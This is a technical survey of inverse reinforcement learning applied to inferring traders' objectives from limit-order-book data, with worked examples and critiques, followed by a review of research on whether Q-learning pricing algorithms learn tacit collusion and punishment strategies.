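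The researcher fits the reward by finding the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. Without discounting, the log-likelihood of the record is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the recorded decisions, plus terms for the market's movements that do not depend on the reward. Suppose a trader faced the same one-off decision ten times, bought seven times and waited three times. The likelihood is highest when the model gives buying a probability of 0.7, which requires the value of buying to exceed the value of waiting by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Only the difference between the two values affects these probabilities, so values of 0.85 and 0 fit the record as well as 100.85 and 100.

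With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the fitting loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess for the weights.
2. Calculate Q and V under those weights, working back from the last period, and derive the policy.
3. Calculate the average total of each feature that this policy would produce.
4. Change each weight by a small step size times the observed total minus the predicted total.
5. Repeat until the totals match.

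If one feature is inventory size, the real trader's total over a day might be 20 while the model predicts 30. With a step size of 0.01, the update lowers that feature's weight by 0.1. Holding inventory then earns the simulated trader slightly less reward, so it holds less on the next pass.

Step 2 requires the researcher to know the transition probabilities and to solve the trader's whole decision problem on every pass, so the basic method suits only small problems. An alternative, Bayesian IRL, returns a probability distribution over rewards, which represents the ambiguity better than a single best reward does. However, Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments.

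Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL is almost the same as a model that economists had been developing independently since the 1980s. The two fields interpret the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists assume that a person always chooses the best action, but that the observer can't see some of the reasons for the choice. In machine learning, the randomness usually represents a preference for variety or stands in for mistakes. The economists' reading seems more natural for trading, where an order that looks like noise may reflect news or a client's instruction that is missing from the data. However, the standard model assumes that these hidden reasons are independent from one period to the next, which is a weakness because a client's instruction to sell may shape a trader's orders all day.

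### More flexible reward functions

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the researcher. It is easy to interpret because each weight shows how much the trader appears to value or dislike a feature, but the choice of features limits which preferences it can represent. For example, if inventory is recorded as a signed number, positive when the trader owns shares and negative when it owes them, a linear reward can favour owning or owing but cannot penalise both.

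*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) lets the reward take almost any smooth shape. A Gaussian process treats the unknown rewards of all states as jointly normally distributed, with a stronger correlation between states that have similar features. Suppose every state's reward starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two states' rewards have a correlation of 0.8. If one reward is 2, the best estimate of the other is 1.6. The algorithm adjusts the rewards at a selected set of states and estimates the rest this way. It maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log-probability of the reward under the Gaussian process. The second term discourages needlessly irregular rewards. The algorithm also learns which features matter to the trader.

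*Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues, 2019) proposed using a Bayesian neural network instead of a Gaussian process. This kind of network has a probability distribution for each weight rather than a fixed number, which makes it less likely to overfit. The method first uses the maximum-entropy likelihood to estimate a separate reward for each state in the demonstrations. It then trains the network to predict those estimates from the states' features. Each state appears in the training data as often as it does in the demonstrations, so the network fits common states most closely. Because the two steps are separate, the method doesn't have to optimise everything together at each iteration, as the Gaussian-process approach does.

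### Adversarial methods

Repeatedly solving the trader's whole decision problem is impractical with a realistic order book. Adversarial methods instead train two models against each other. A policy generates trades, and a discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the real trader. The discriminator learns to distinguish real trades from generated ones, while the policy learns to generate trades that the discriminator gives a high D.

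*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which uses this contest to copy the trader's policy. Once the copy is perfect, the discriminator can only guess, so D is 0.5 for every state and action. Fu and colleagues point out that a function with the same value everywhere is useless as a reward.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a special form:

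D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the generating policy takes action a in state s, and f is a function the discriminator learns. The policy receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Suppose the real trader and the policy reach a certain state equally often, and the trader buys there 60 per cent of the time but the policy only 20 per cent. The best discriminator sets D for buying to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so exp(f) = 0.6. The policy's reward for buying is then log 3, or about 1.1, so it learns to buy more often. When it buys 60 per cent of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero, but f still equals log 0.6.

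The discriminator therefore retains some information, though not yet the trader's objective. In the ideal case, f is just the logarithm of the real trader's own action probabilities. Used as a reward, it pays the agent for doing whatever the trader usually did. Rawat and Rust use this same reward to illustrate the identification problem, since it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. To separate objectives from habits, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

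f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + δh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on how the market moves, and g can be the reward.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot. According to Rawat and Rust, when Fu's team disabled two of the robot's legs, the policy copied by GAIL failed completely, but an agent trained on the AIRL reward learned a new way to crawl.

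The guarantee that g equals the true reward up to a constant requires much more than the experiment suggests. The true reward must depend only on the state, the outcome of each action must be certain, the states must be linked in a particular way, and training must reach the best possible solution. Gleave and Toyer call these assumptions strong. Trading violates at least the second, because nobody knows in advance whether a limit order will fill. Trading rewards also usually depend on the action, so changes in g can offset changes in h.

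An extra assumption can help to infer rewards that depend on the action taken. Rawat and Rust discuss work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any time. Setting the reward for stopping to zero provides a baseline for measuring the reward for reading on. Leaving the market with no inventory might provide a similar baseline for a trader.

### An experiment with a one-level order book

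Roa-Vicens and colleagues tested three methods on a simulated trader whose reward they knew: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a linear reward, Gaussian-process IRL and their own Bayesian neural network. Their order book has only one level on each side, and its state leaves out prices and includes only the number of orders at the best bid, the number at the best ask and the trader's inventory.

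In each step, three background traders place one order each, at either the bid or the ask. The probability that a background trader chooses the bid is

exp(bids / τ) / [exp(bids / τ) + exp(asks / τ)]

where "bids" and "asks" are the numbers of orders left from the previous step. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and the three traders have temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If one bid and no asks are left, the trader with τ = 1 chooses the bid 73 per cent of the time, the one with τ = 0.5 does so 88 per cent of the time, and the one with τ = 0.1 almost always.

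The expert decides how many orders to match on each side, up to three in total. It sees the orders left from the previous step but trades against the three new ones, so it has to predict where they will be. If it tries to match one bid and two asks, and two bids and one ask arrive, it matches one of each and leaves one bid. An episode lasts five steps, or ends early if the expert's inventory goes beyond 5 in either direction.

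Roa-Vicens and colleagues gave the expert one of two rewards:

- **Linear:** 3 − bids left − asks left, which is the number of orders matched.
- **Exponential:** 1 − exp[−α × (orders matched − β × size of inventory)], where α and β set the expert's aversion to risk.

In the example above, the linear reward is 2. It has no direct penalty for inventory, but exceeding the limit ends the episode and forfeits later rewards, so the expert still has a reason to limit its inventory. The exponential reward penalises inventory directly and punishes bad outcomes more than it rewards good ones. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, matching three orders with no inventory earns 0.95, and matching three with an inventory of 4 earns 0.63. Matching only one with an inventory of 4 earns −1.72.

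The researchers ran each method on 512 demonstrations and then kept doubling the number up to 16,384. They scored the results by expected value difference (EVD):

EVD = expected total reward of the expert's optimal policy − expected total reward of the policy derived from the inferred reward

Both totals use the expert's true reward. If the optimal policy earns 10 on average and the policy derived from the inferred reward earns 9.5, the EVD is 0.5. The researchers estimated each score from 100,000 simulated episodes.

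All three methods recovered the linear reward fairly well, in that the resulting policies had a low EVD. With the exponential reward, the Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network did significantly better than the linear method. The neural network began to outperform the Gaussian process as the number of demonstrations grew, and it needed less computing time.

The linear method's failure is unsurprising, because the exponential reward falls as inventory moves away from zero in either direction, and no weighted sum with signed inventory as a feature can reproduce that. Adding the size of the inventory as a separate feature would probably have closed part of the gap. The result is still useful because the other two methods found the pattern without that feature.

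### What the score leaves out

Roa-Vicens and colleagues compare returns because different rewards could have produced the same behaviour. Their measure, expected value difference (EVD), ignores differences between rewards that don't affect how well the resulting policy performs. For example, if a trader maximised cash flow and a method inferred "cash flow plus the change in inventory value", the inferred reward would look badly wrong in a direct comparison, but its EVD would be zero.

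It also misses some important differences. The researchers calculated the EVD in the same market that produced the demonstrations, where a reward that merely encodes the expert's habits could score almost perfectly. A low EVD is good evidence that the inferred reward leads to competent trading in that market, but much weaker evidence that it would predict the trader's response to new rules or competitors. Imitation learning could also have achieved a low EVD, so the experiment does not test the main reason for preferring IRL.

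The market is also very small. At most three orders can be left at the end of a step, which allows ten combinations of bids and asks. With 11 permitted inventory levels, the expert can face at most 110 situations. Even 512 five-step demonstrations contain up to 2,560 decisions, or about 23 per situation, and 16,384 demonstrations contain up to about 745 per situation. Episodes start from a randomly chosen situation, which spreads the data across them. In a real order book, most situations occur only once, so a method has to generalise from similar ones.

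The experiment also leaves out several other difficulties of real trading. It has no prices, so the expert cannot lose money to better-informed traders, and its reward is the number of matched orders rather than profit. The observer knows the expert's inventory and the transition probabilities exactly, although outsiders seldom see a real trader's inventory. The background traders follow fixed rules, so the experiment does not show how inference would work when several traders react to one another. It also did not test AIRL, which *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later applied to a market model built from exchange data.

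The EVD can be calculated only in experiments like this one, where the expert's true reward is known. When the expert is a human trader or another firm's algorithm, the researcher doesn't know the reward and is trying to infer it.

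## Does reward inference work on real order data?

Real traders' objectives are unknown, so researchers have tested reward inference on market data in two indirect ways. In one, they check whether they can distinguish real traders by their inferred rewards. In the other, they train a program to trade in a model of a real market, infer its reward from its decisions, and measure how much a copy of the program earns. Both tests have had some success, but neither shows that the method can recover a real trader's objective.

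### Telling E-Mini traders apart

*Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, by Yang, Qiao and colleagues, uses a month of orders for the E-Mini S&P 500 future, a contract on the US stock index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the paper, and *Quantitative Finance* published it in 2015. The data come from an audit trail that records every order, change, cancellation and trade to the millisecond, along with the account responsible. About 10,000 accounts traded on a typical day. The paper gives the date of the data as October 2012, but the trading days it lists fit the calendar for October 2010.

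The state in their model has five variables: the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the best, second, third and fifth price levels, and the trader's inventory. Each variable is high if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean, low if it is more than 1.96 below, and neutral otherwise, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. If the variables were independent and normally distributed, all five would be neutral about 77 per cent of the time, so most of a trader's decisions would fall into a single state. The trader can place or cancel an order in any of ten price ranges, or send a market order to buy or sell, for a total of 22 actions.

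Yang and colleagues used two methods to infer a separate reward function from each two-hour sample of a trader's activity. Linear IRL gives each state a reward and assumes that the trader always takes the same action there. Their Gaussian-process method gives each combination of state and action a reward and allows the trader's action in a given state to vary, as real traders' actions do. In one example state from the paper, the most common action made up 26 per cent of the observations and the next most common 23 per cent, so keeping only the most common action discards almost three quarters of the data for that state.

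The researchers then used the rewards as input to a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that learns a boundary between two groups. They took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume and collected four samples a day from each over 20 days, or 80 samples per account. For each pair of accounts, they trained the classifier on 60 randomly chosen samples, tested it on the remaining 20, and repeated this 100 times. With Gaussian-process rewards, it chose the right account 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and 80 per cent of the time for the hardest pair. With linear rewards, the average was 60.4 per cent, when guessing would give 50. (The paper's conclusion puts the gap between the methods at 6 per cent, which doesn't match these results.)

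Linear IRL had been much more accurate in simulation. Yang's dissertation, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, reports accuracy of more than 90 per cent in a simulated E-Mini market. That task was probably easier, because it involved distinguishing high-frequency trading from other strategies, whereas most of the ten real accounts were high-frequency traders. Even so, the difference is a reason to be cautious about methods that have worked only on simulated traders.

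### What the accuracy proves

The 96.5 per cent figure is for a choice between two accounts. To pick the right account out of ten, the classifier would have to get nine such comparisons right. If the errors were independent, it would do so only about 73 per cent of the time. A regulator trying to pick one trader out of thousands would have a much harder task.

The samples also overlapped. Each day's two morning samples shared an hour of trading, as did its two afternoon samples. Because the researchers split the samples at random, a test sample's overlapping partner was in the training data about three quarters of the time. The classifier had therefore often trained on half of the period it was tested on. Training on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth would have avoided this and also shown whether the rewards stay recognisable over time.

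The classifier might have done equally well without rewards, using only counts of how often each trader took each action in each state, but Yang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

A classifier can identify traders from their inferred rewards even if those rewards are wrong. Suppose two traders both want to maximise cash profit, but one has a faster connection and so cancels orders that the other leaves in the book. IRL attributes differences in behaviour to differences in objectives, so it would give the two traders different rewards, and the classifier would separate them easily. Adding the same potential-based shaping term to every trader's reward wouldn't affect the classification, since the differences between the rewards would stay the same. High accuracy therefore shows that the inferred rewards reflect stable features of each trader's behaviour. This could help a regulator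 notice that an account has changed its strategy, but predicting how a trader would respond to a new rule requires knowing the trader's actual objective.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with a rule that their co-author Kirilenko had developed with others. The rule sorts accounts by summary statistics such as daily volume and end-of-day position. For example, it labels an account with high volume and low inventory a high-frequency trader. Only 36 per cent of 120 high-volume accounts kept the same label under this rule for all four weeks.

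For this comparison, the researchers grouped accounts with similar rewards. Among the ten largest accounts, they considered three to be "opportunistic" traders, whose end-of-day positions varied widely, and the rest to be high-frequency traders. Grouping by the Gaussian-process rewards reproduced this division exactly, while linear IRL and the summary rule each misplaced one trader. In a second group of ten, both IRL methods matched the researchers' labels, and the summary rule again misplaced one trader.

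Reward inference therefore beat the summary rule by one trader in ten each time. No true labels existed, so the researchers judged the correct answers themselves, mainly from charts of volume and end-of-day positions. The summary rule uses much the same statistics, so this is a poor test of whether rewards contain information that summary statistics miss.

### Copying trained programs in a model of Tencent's order book

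Researchers who train the traders themselves know what those traders are trying to achieve. In *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained traders in a market model based on trading in Tencent shares in Hong Kong. They built the model from 60 trading days between January and March 2018 and used the next 20, in April, for testing.

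The model works in three steps. A neural network compresses the 120 numbers in the last ten order book updates into 12. A second network takes those 12 numbers and the agent's action and gives a probability distribution for the next 12. A regression model then calculates the agent's reward.

Unlike a replay of historical orders, this market can respond to the agent. Its model learns the response from what usually followed recorded trades, treating those trades as if they were the agent's actions. The response may be wrong because the reasons real traders had for trading may also have moved the price. If good news leads people to buy and also pushes up the price, the model may overestimate how much buying raises the price.

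Roa-Vicens and colleagues trained three expert traders in this model, each with a different RL algorithm, and recorded 100 runs of 1,000 decisions from each. They then tried to copy each expert with AIRL, which infers a reward, and with GAIL, which only imitates. The table shows average returns on the April data, with each copy's share of its expert's return in brackets.

| Expert's training algorithm | Expert | AIRL copy | GAIL copy |
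|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double deep Q-learning | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

AIRL did better than imitation in all three cases, although it recovered only about half of the returns of the two stronger experts. The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because it is for the weakest expert. Even the GAIL copies of the two stronger experts, which recovered less than 40 per cent of their experts' returns, earned more than the weakest expert.

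The experts were trained programs, not human traders. They based their decisions on the same 12 numbers the observer could see, and had no clients, private news or positions in other markets. This makes their objectives much easier to infer than a real trading firm's.

The three experts also learned in the same model, with the same source of rewards, so they differed more in skill than in objective. An ideal method would have inferred equivalent rewards from all three, and an agent trained on that reward could have outperformed the weakest expert. Instead, the AIRL copy of the weakest expert earned about half as much as the copy of the strongest. IRL usually assumes the expert is close to optimal, but the weakest expert earned only 29 per cent of what the strongest did. AIRL seems to have learned the weakest expert's mistakes along with its objective.

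Roa-Vicens and colleagues attribute AIRL's advantage over imitation to rewards that remain valid when the market changes. Prices and volatility differed between January to March and April, but the experiment tested policies that AIRL had already learned from the January to March data. A more direct test would train a new agent on the inferred reward in the April market, much as Fu and colleagues retrained their robot after disabling two of its legs.

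### Whole markets, investors and combined experts

Without records of individual accounts, a researcher can try to infer an objective for the market as a whole. Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues (2017) did this in *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, using November 2012 data for 42 stocks on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. They divided the month into periods of 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes and grouped the periods into states by changes in price, spread, volume and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. They treated the market as a single trader that bought when the average price rose and sold when it fell, then inferred a linear reward for it at each time scale.

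States with narrow spreads received low rewards. When the researchers sorted similar states into six groups, five of the groups had positive rewards at some time scales and negative ones at others. This fits their conjecture that different kinds of traders operate at different time scales, but they acknowledge that the results are hard to explain without knowing the truth. They use the price change to determine the action, which is a serious weakness. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a rising price doesn't mean the market as a whole decided to buy. The price change also helps define the state, so some of the pattern may come from how they constructed the data.

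An outsider rarely knows the market's transition probabilities. Xu (2026), in *Model-Free Inference of Investor Preferences*, avoids needing them by using relative-entropy IRL, which reweights sampled histories instead of solving the investor's whole decision problem. A history gets more weight if it earns a high reward under the candidate reward function, and less if the behaviour that generated the samples was likely to produce it. The unknown probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each weight, so they cancel.

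The method still needs the probability of each observed action, which is hard to estimate when most situations occur only once. Xu estimates it from the most similar recorded situations. For example, if an investor bought in 12 of the 20 most similar cases, the estimated probability of buying is 60 per cent. Xu also proposes a statistical test of the estimates, though the abstract names no dataset and gives no results. Such a test could show that an estimated reward is stable, but the estimate may still represent the wrong objective.

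Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used daily closing prices for 30 stocks each from the US, the UK, India and Taiwan. Their five experts were four standard trading rules and one RL agent. They combined the experts into a barycentre, a kind of weighted average that gives more weight to experts with better risk-adjusted returns. A new policy learned to imitate this average on data from 2010 to 2020, then trained on actual market returns from 2021 to 2023.

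Between January 2024 and September 2025, the policy had the highest return of the methods tested in every market. In the US it gained 54 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the index and 43 per cent for the best competing method. This suggests that imitation can be a useful starting point for training a trading program, but it is little evidence that objectives can be inferred, because Orra and colleagues deliberately avoid recovering an explicit reward and the final policy also learned directly from market returns. Averaging the experts would also make any inferred objective hard to interpret. For example, if one of two equally weighted experts always buys ten shares and the other always sells ten, the average expert doesn't trade.

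### Confidential data and hidden information

The E-Mini study was possible because its authors included a former CFTC employee and three former contractors, and because the audit trail identified each account. Market data sold to the public usually leave out who sent each order, so an outsider can't tell which orders came from the same account. The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes IRL as especially valuable in finance because true objectives are rarely known. This lack of known objectives also makes IRL's results especially hard to check.

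Many researchers therefore use simulated investors. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) tests whether a method can recover risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs and a preference for socially responsible investments from artificial portfolios. In *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) combined real 2021 prices for 30 US stocks with simulated investors whose objective rewarded profit but penalized buying stocks whose prices fluctuated too much. From a year of observations of one investor, their method produced a policy that scored 387 on that investor's true objective, while the investor scored 403. However, the method had already been trained on 50 other investors with the same kind of objective, and without that training it scored only 257.

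Real objectives may not fit such a simple formula. In *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*, Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025) point out that fund managers pursue complex combinations of competing goals. They model managers' strategies without specifying a utility function.

An observer who lacks information about a trader can also infer the wrong preference. Suppose a trader buys E-Mini futures to offset a bet against the same shares in the stock market. Someone who sees only the futures account would conclude that the trader likes holding a large position, when the trader is holding it to reduce risk. More data from the futures market would not correct this error.

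Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, studied a related problem using data from more than 9,000 experimental markets in which people traded up to three units each. The experimenters had told each buyer what a unit was worth to them, so Qian and Yu could check the values they inferred from the bids against the true ones, which is rarely possible. They trained a bidding program in simulated markets, then looked for the values that would make the program most likely to bid as the real buyers had. The average error was 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the best of eight alternatives.

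This is better evidence about human traders than the Tencent experiment, although the task was much simpler than inferring a whole reward function. The result also depended on buyers' attitudes to risk. A cautious buyer bids close to the unit's full value to be sure of getting it, while a risk-taker bids low in the hope of a bargain, so in Qian and Yu's example a bid of 90 could come from a cautious buyer who values the unit at 100 or a risk-taker who values it at 200. When they assumed that buyers were cautious, they underestimated most of the values. Estimating risk preference along with the values reduced this error, but they could confirm the improvement only because they knew the true values.

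### Traders who change or are still learning

Most IRL methods fit one reward to the whole record. In the E-Mini data, high-frequency traders sometimes behaved like opportunistic traders for a short period, and vice versa. If a firm makes markets in the morning and executes a client's order in the afternoon, a single reward fitted to the whole day may describe neither activity. Shorter samples reduce this mixing but leave fewer decisions from which to infer each reward.

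A trader may also keep the same objective but get better at pursuing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically. They assume either that the agent's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that its behaviour converges on a noisy version of the optimal policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods under these assumptions and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

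Neither assumption is safe for independent learners in a shared market. The two market makers described earlier, for example, kept quoting 3 ticks because they undervalued undercutting. An observer who assumed that both were acting optimally would have to explain their restraint differently, perhaps by inferring that they disliked quoting 2 ticks or cared about each other's profits.

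## Can pricing algorithms learn to collude on their own?

When two trading programs avoid undercutting each other, their orders alone don't show whether they have learned that undercutting brings retaliation or have never learned that it is profitable. A researcher who trained them can test this by forcing one to undercut the other once after training and observing what follows. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with simulated sellers of ordinary goods, and later work on collusion among trading programs builds on their experiment.

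### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The two firms in the experiment sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and customers may also buy nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period. Under this formula, known as logit demand, a lower price wins some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The one-shot Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, at which each firm earns 0.22. Joint profit is highest at about 1.93, where each earns 0.34. If one firm stays at 1.93, the other does best in the short run by cutting to about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20.

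Each firm is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95, and its state is the two prices from the previous period. It chooses its price at random in period t with probability exp(−βt), so its first choice is always random. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the firms still choose at random 14 per cent of the time after half a million periods. A session ends when neither firm's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. With learning and exploration settings in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 periods on average.

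Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of these settings, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the joint maximum, ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations and was 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Both firms ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of the main sessions. In the rest, they settled on two different prices or a repeating cycle.

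Memory and patience both mattered. Without memory, the index was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would produce by itself, and with a discount factor of 0.35 it was 0.16. One would expect both results if high prices depend on threats.

In this experiment both firms set their prices simultaneously. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learners took turns instead. The learners converged on collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly settled into asymmetric cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues caution that turn-taking models usually commit each firm to its price for two periods, which may make coordination easier, whereas real software can reprice at any time.

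### Forcing a price cut

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues used an imposed-deviation test:

1. Let both programs finish learning and settle on their long-run prices.
2. For one period, override one program and make it charge whatever price would earn the most in that period. The rival follows its learned strategy.
3. Hand control back to the first program and record both prices until they settle again.
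4. Add up the first program's discounted profits from the forced cut onwards, and compare them with what it would have earned without the cut.

In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, when one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the deviating firm's discounted profits in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

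The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever. According to the researchers, this is because one program would soon cut its price by accident while both were still experimenting, and this would trap them in a price war.

Prices might drift back to their old level after any disturbance, so their return alone does not establish punishment. Calvano and colleagues reply that after a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut in the next period. They consider this hard to explain as drift but natural as punishment.

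Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test and saw the same pattern, but they also forced some prices up. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival responded to a price increase by cutting its own price, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every starting state. Even pairs of random Q-tables, which had learned nothing, returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, though they took almost three times as long. A punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so the response to price increases doesn't rule one out, but it makes the drop and recovery much weaker evidence of punishment.

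They also matched each trained program with a partner that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then competes for ever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut this partner. This shows that the programs had not learned a general rule about avoiding retaliation. It doesn't rule out threats within the original pairs, because none of the programs had met such a partner in training.

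The two teams also disagree about how close the original pairs were to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions, neither program could gain by changing its strategy in the states they reached, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put the average gain from the best possible reply at 17.5 per cent. They think the earlier calculation considered only a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy, whereas theirs allows a sequence of changes. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. A pair can therefore pass the imposed-deviation test without being in equilibrium.

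### High prices by mistake

The main objection to this research is that high prices may come from too little exploration, as with the market makers described earlier that undervalued undercutting and stopped trying it. According to Lee's literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Abada and Lambin showed in 2023 that seemingly collusive outcomes can arise this way. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov addressed the same question in *Collusion by mistake* (2024).

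Signs of the problem appeared before 2020. Calvano and colleagues discuss 2008 work by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. The learners held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, which threats can't explain.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had pricing programs estimate the profit that every price would have earned, not just the one they charged, and update all of those values at once. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that this makes learning much faster but typically brings prices down to the competitive level. These firms could still gain from collusion, so the high prices in other simulations seem to depend at least partly on the programs not learning what other prices would have earned.

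Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that Asker's team had studied programs that explore mechanically rather than at random. A program explores mechanically if its table starts with values that are far too high. Each price it tries does worse than the table predicted, so the program moves on to the next one without any random choices. The 2020 experiment had produced almost perfect collusion with this set-up. Calvano's team maintains that programs learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random.

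Their 2020 results give this reply some support. Profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow, although too much exploration or overly slow learning reduced them. If a shortage of exploration were the whole explanation, more exploration should have lowered profits. More exploration also made the two programs more likely to end up in equilibrium.

By contrast, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learners that kept experimenting at a high enough rate did not collude at all. This result fits both explanations, because constant experimentation corrects mistaken estimates and also produces accidental price cuts that make a threat harder to sustain.

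### A proof for two prices

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies a game small enough for a mathematical proof. Two Q-learners that remember only the previous round repeatedly choose between cooperating and competing. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, they move from always competing to a strategy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". A player using Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and competes if their choices differed. If one undercuts the other, both compete for one round and then cooperate again.

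For Pavlov to be an equilibrium, this brief punishment has to outweigh the gain from undercutting:

δ > (undercutting profit − cooperative profit) / (cooperative profit − competitive profit)

In the earlier example of two market makers, undercutting earned 200 ticks, cooperating 150 and competing 100. The right-hand side is therefore 1, so Pavlov fails at any discount factor below 1. If undercutting earned 180 instead, the threshold would be 0.6. At δ = 0.95, a market maker that undercut would then gain 30 ticks now and lose 50 in the next period, which are worth 47.5 today.

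With these payoffs and no random choices, learning could proceed as follows:

1. Both market makers start by quoting 2 ticks and earn 100 each period. Their estimate for quoting 2 again falls towards 100 / (1 − 0.95) = 2000. Their estimate for quoting 3, which they haven't yet tried, started at 2300. When the first estimate falls below 2300, both switch to 3.
2. After a period at 3, both still expect to do better by quoting 2, so they alternate between the two quotes. The estimate for going back to 2 falls towards 2487, which is what alternating for ever is worth.
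3. Their untested estimate for staying at 3 started at 2700. Once the estimate for going back to 2 falls below that, both stay at 3, and the estimate for staying rises towards 3000.

The two players switch at exactly the same moment because the proof uses self-play, in which they share a single Q-table. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

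The starting values must also be optimistic. In this example, the estimates for quoting 3 must start above 2000, the true value of competing for ever. The players therefore explore mechanically, which Calvano's team associates with spurious collusion. Yet neither player can gain by deviating from the strategy they end up with, so optimistic starting values don't always lead to a mistake. The result also holds with high probability when players sometimes choose at random, provided they do so rarely and learn slowly. In simulations where players took the action they thought worse 20 per cent of the time, cooperation never emerged.

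*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms learn either to punish permanently or to return gradually to the collusive price. The gradual return is closer to what Calvano and colleagues saw. Both proofs show that Q-learners can learn real punishment strategies, but neither establishes how often programs would meet the conditions in practice.

### From a million periods to fifty thousand

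If firms changed their prices once an hour, 850,000 periods would last 97 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a *Management Science* critique of this research, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also objects that the simulated competitors all use the same algorithm.

Firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them, but the programs would then face rivals they had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The new pairs learned to raise their prices again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the old level. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested new pairs with learning switched off, a similar index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and stayed there.

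A trading program that updates once a second would complete 850,000 periods in about 36 trading days of six and a half hours. But Calvano and colleagues warn that their model can't be applied to financial markets as it stands, because supply and demand work differently there and firms usually have less power over prices. They add that even a small effect on prices could be worth a great deal.

Frick tested whether a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns faster in the original pricing game. It uses neural networks, so it can choose any price within a range and apply what it learns about one price to similar ones. It also learns to experiment more in situations where the best price is less clear.

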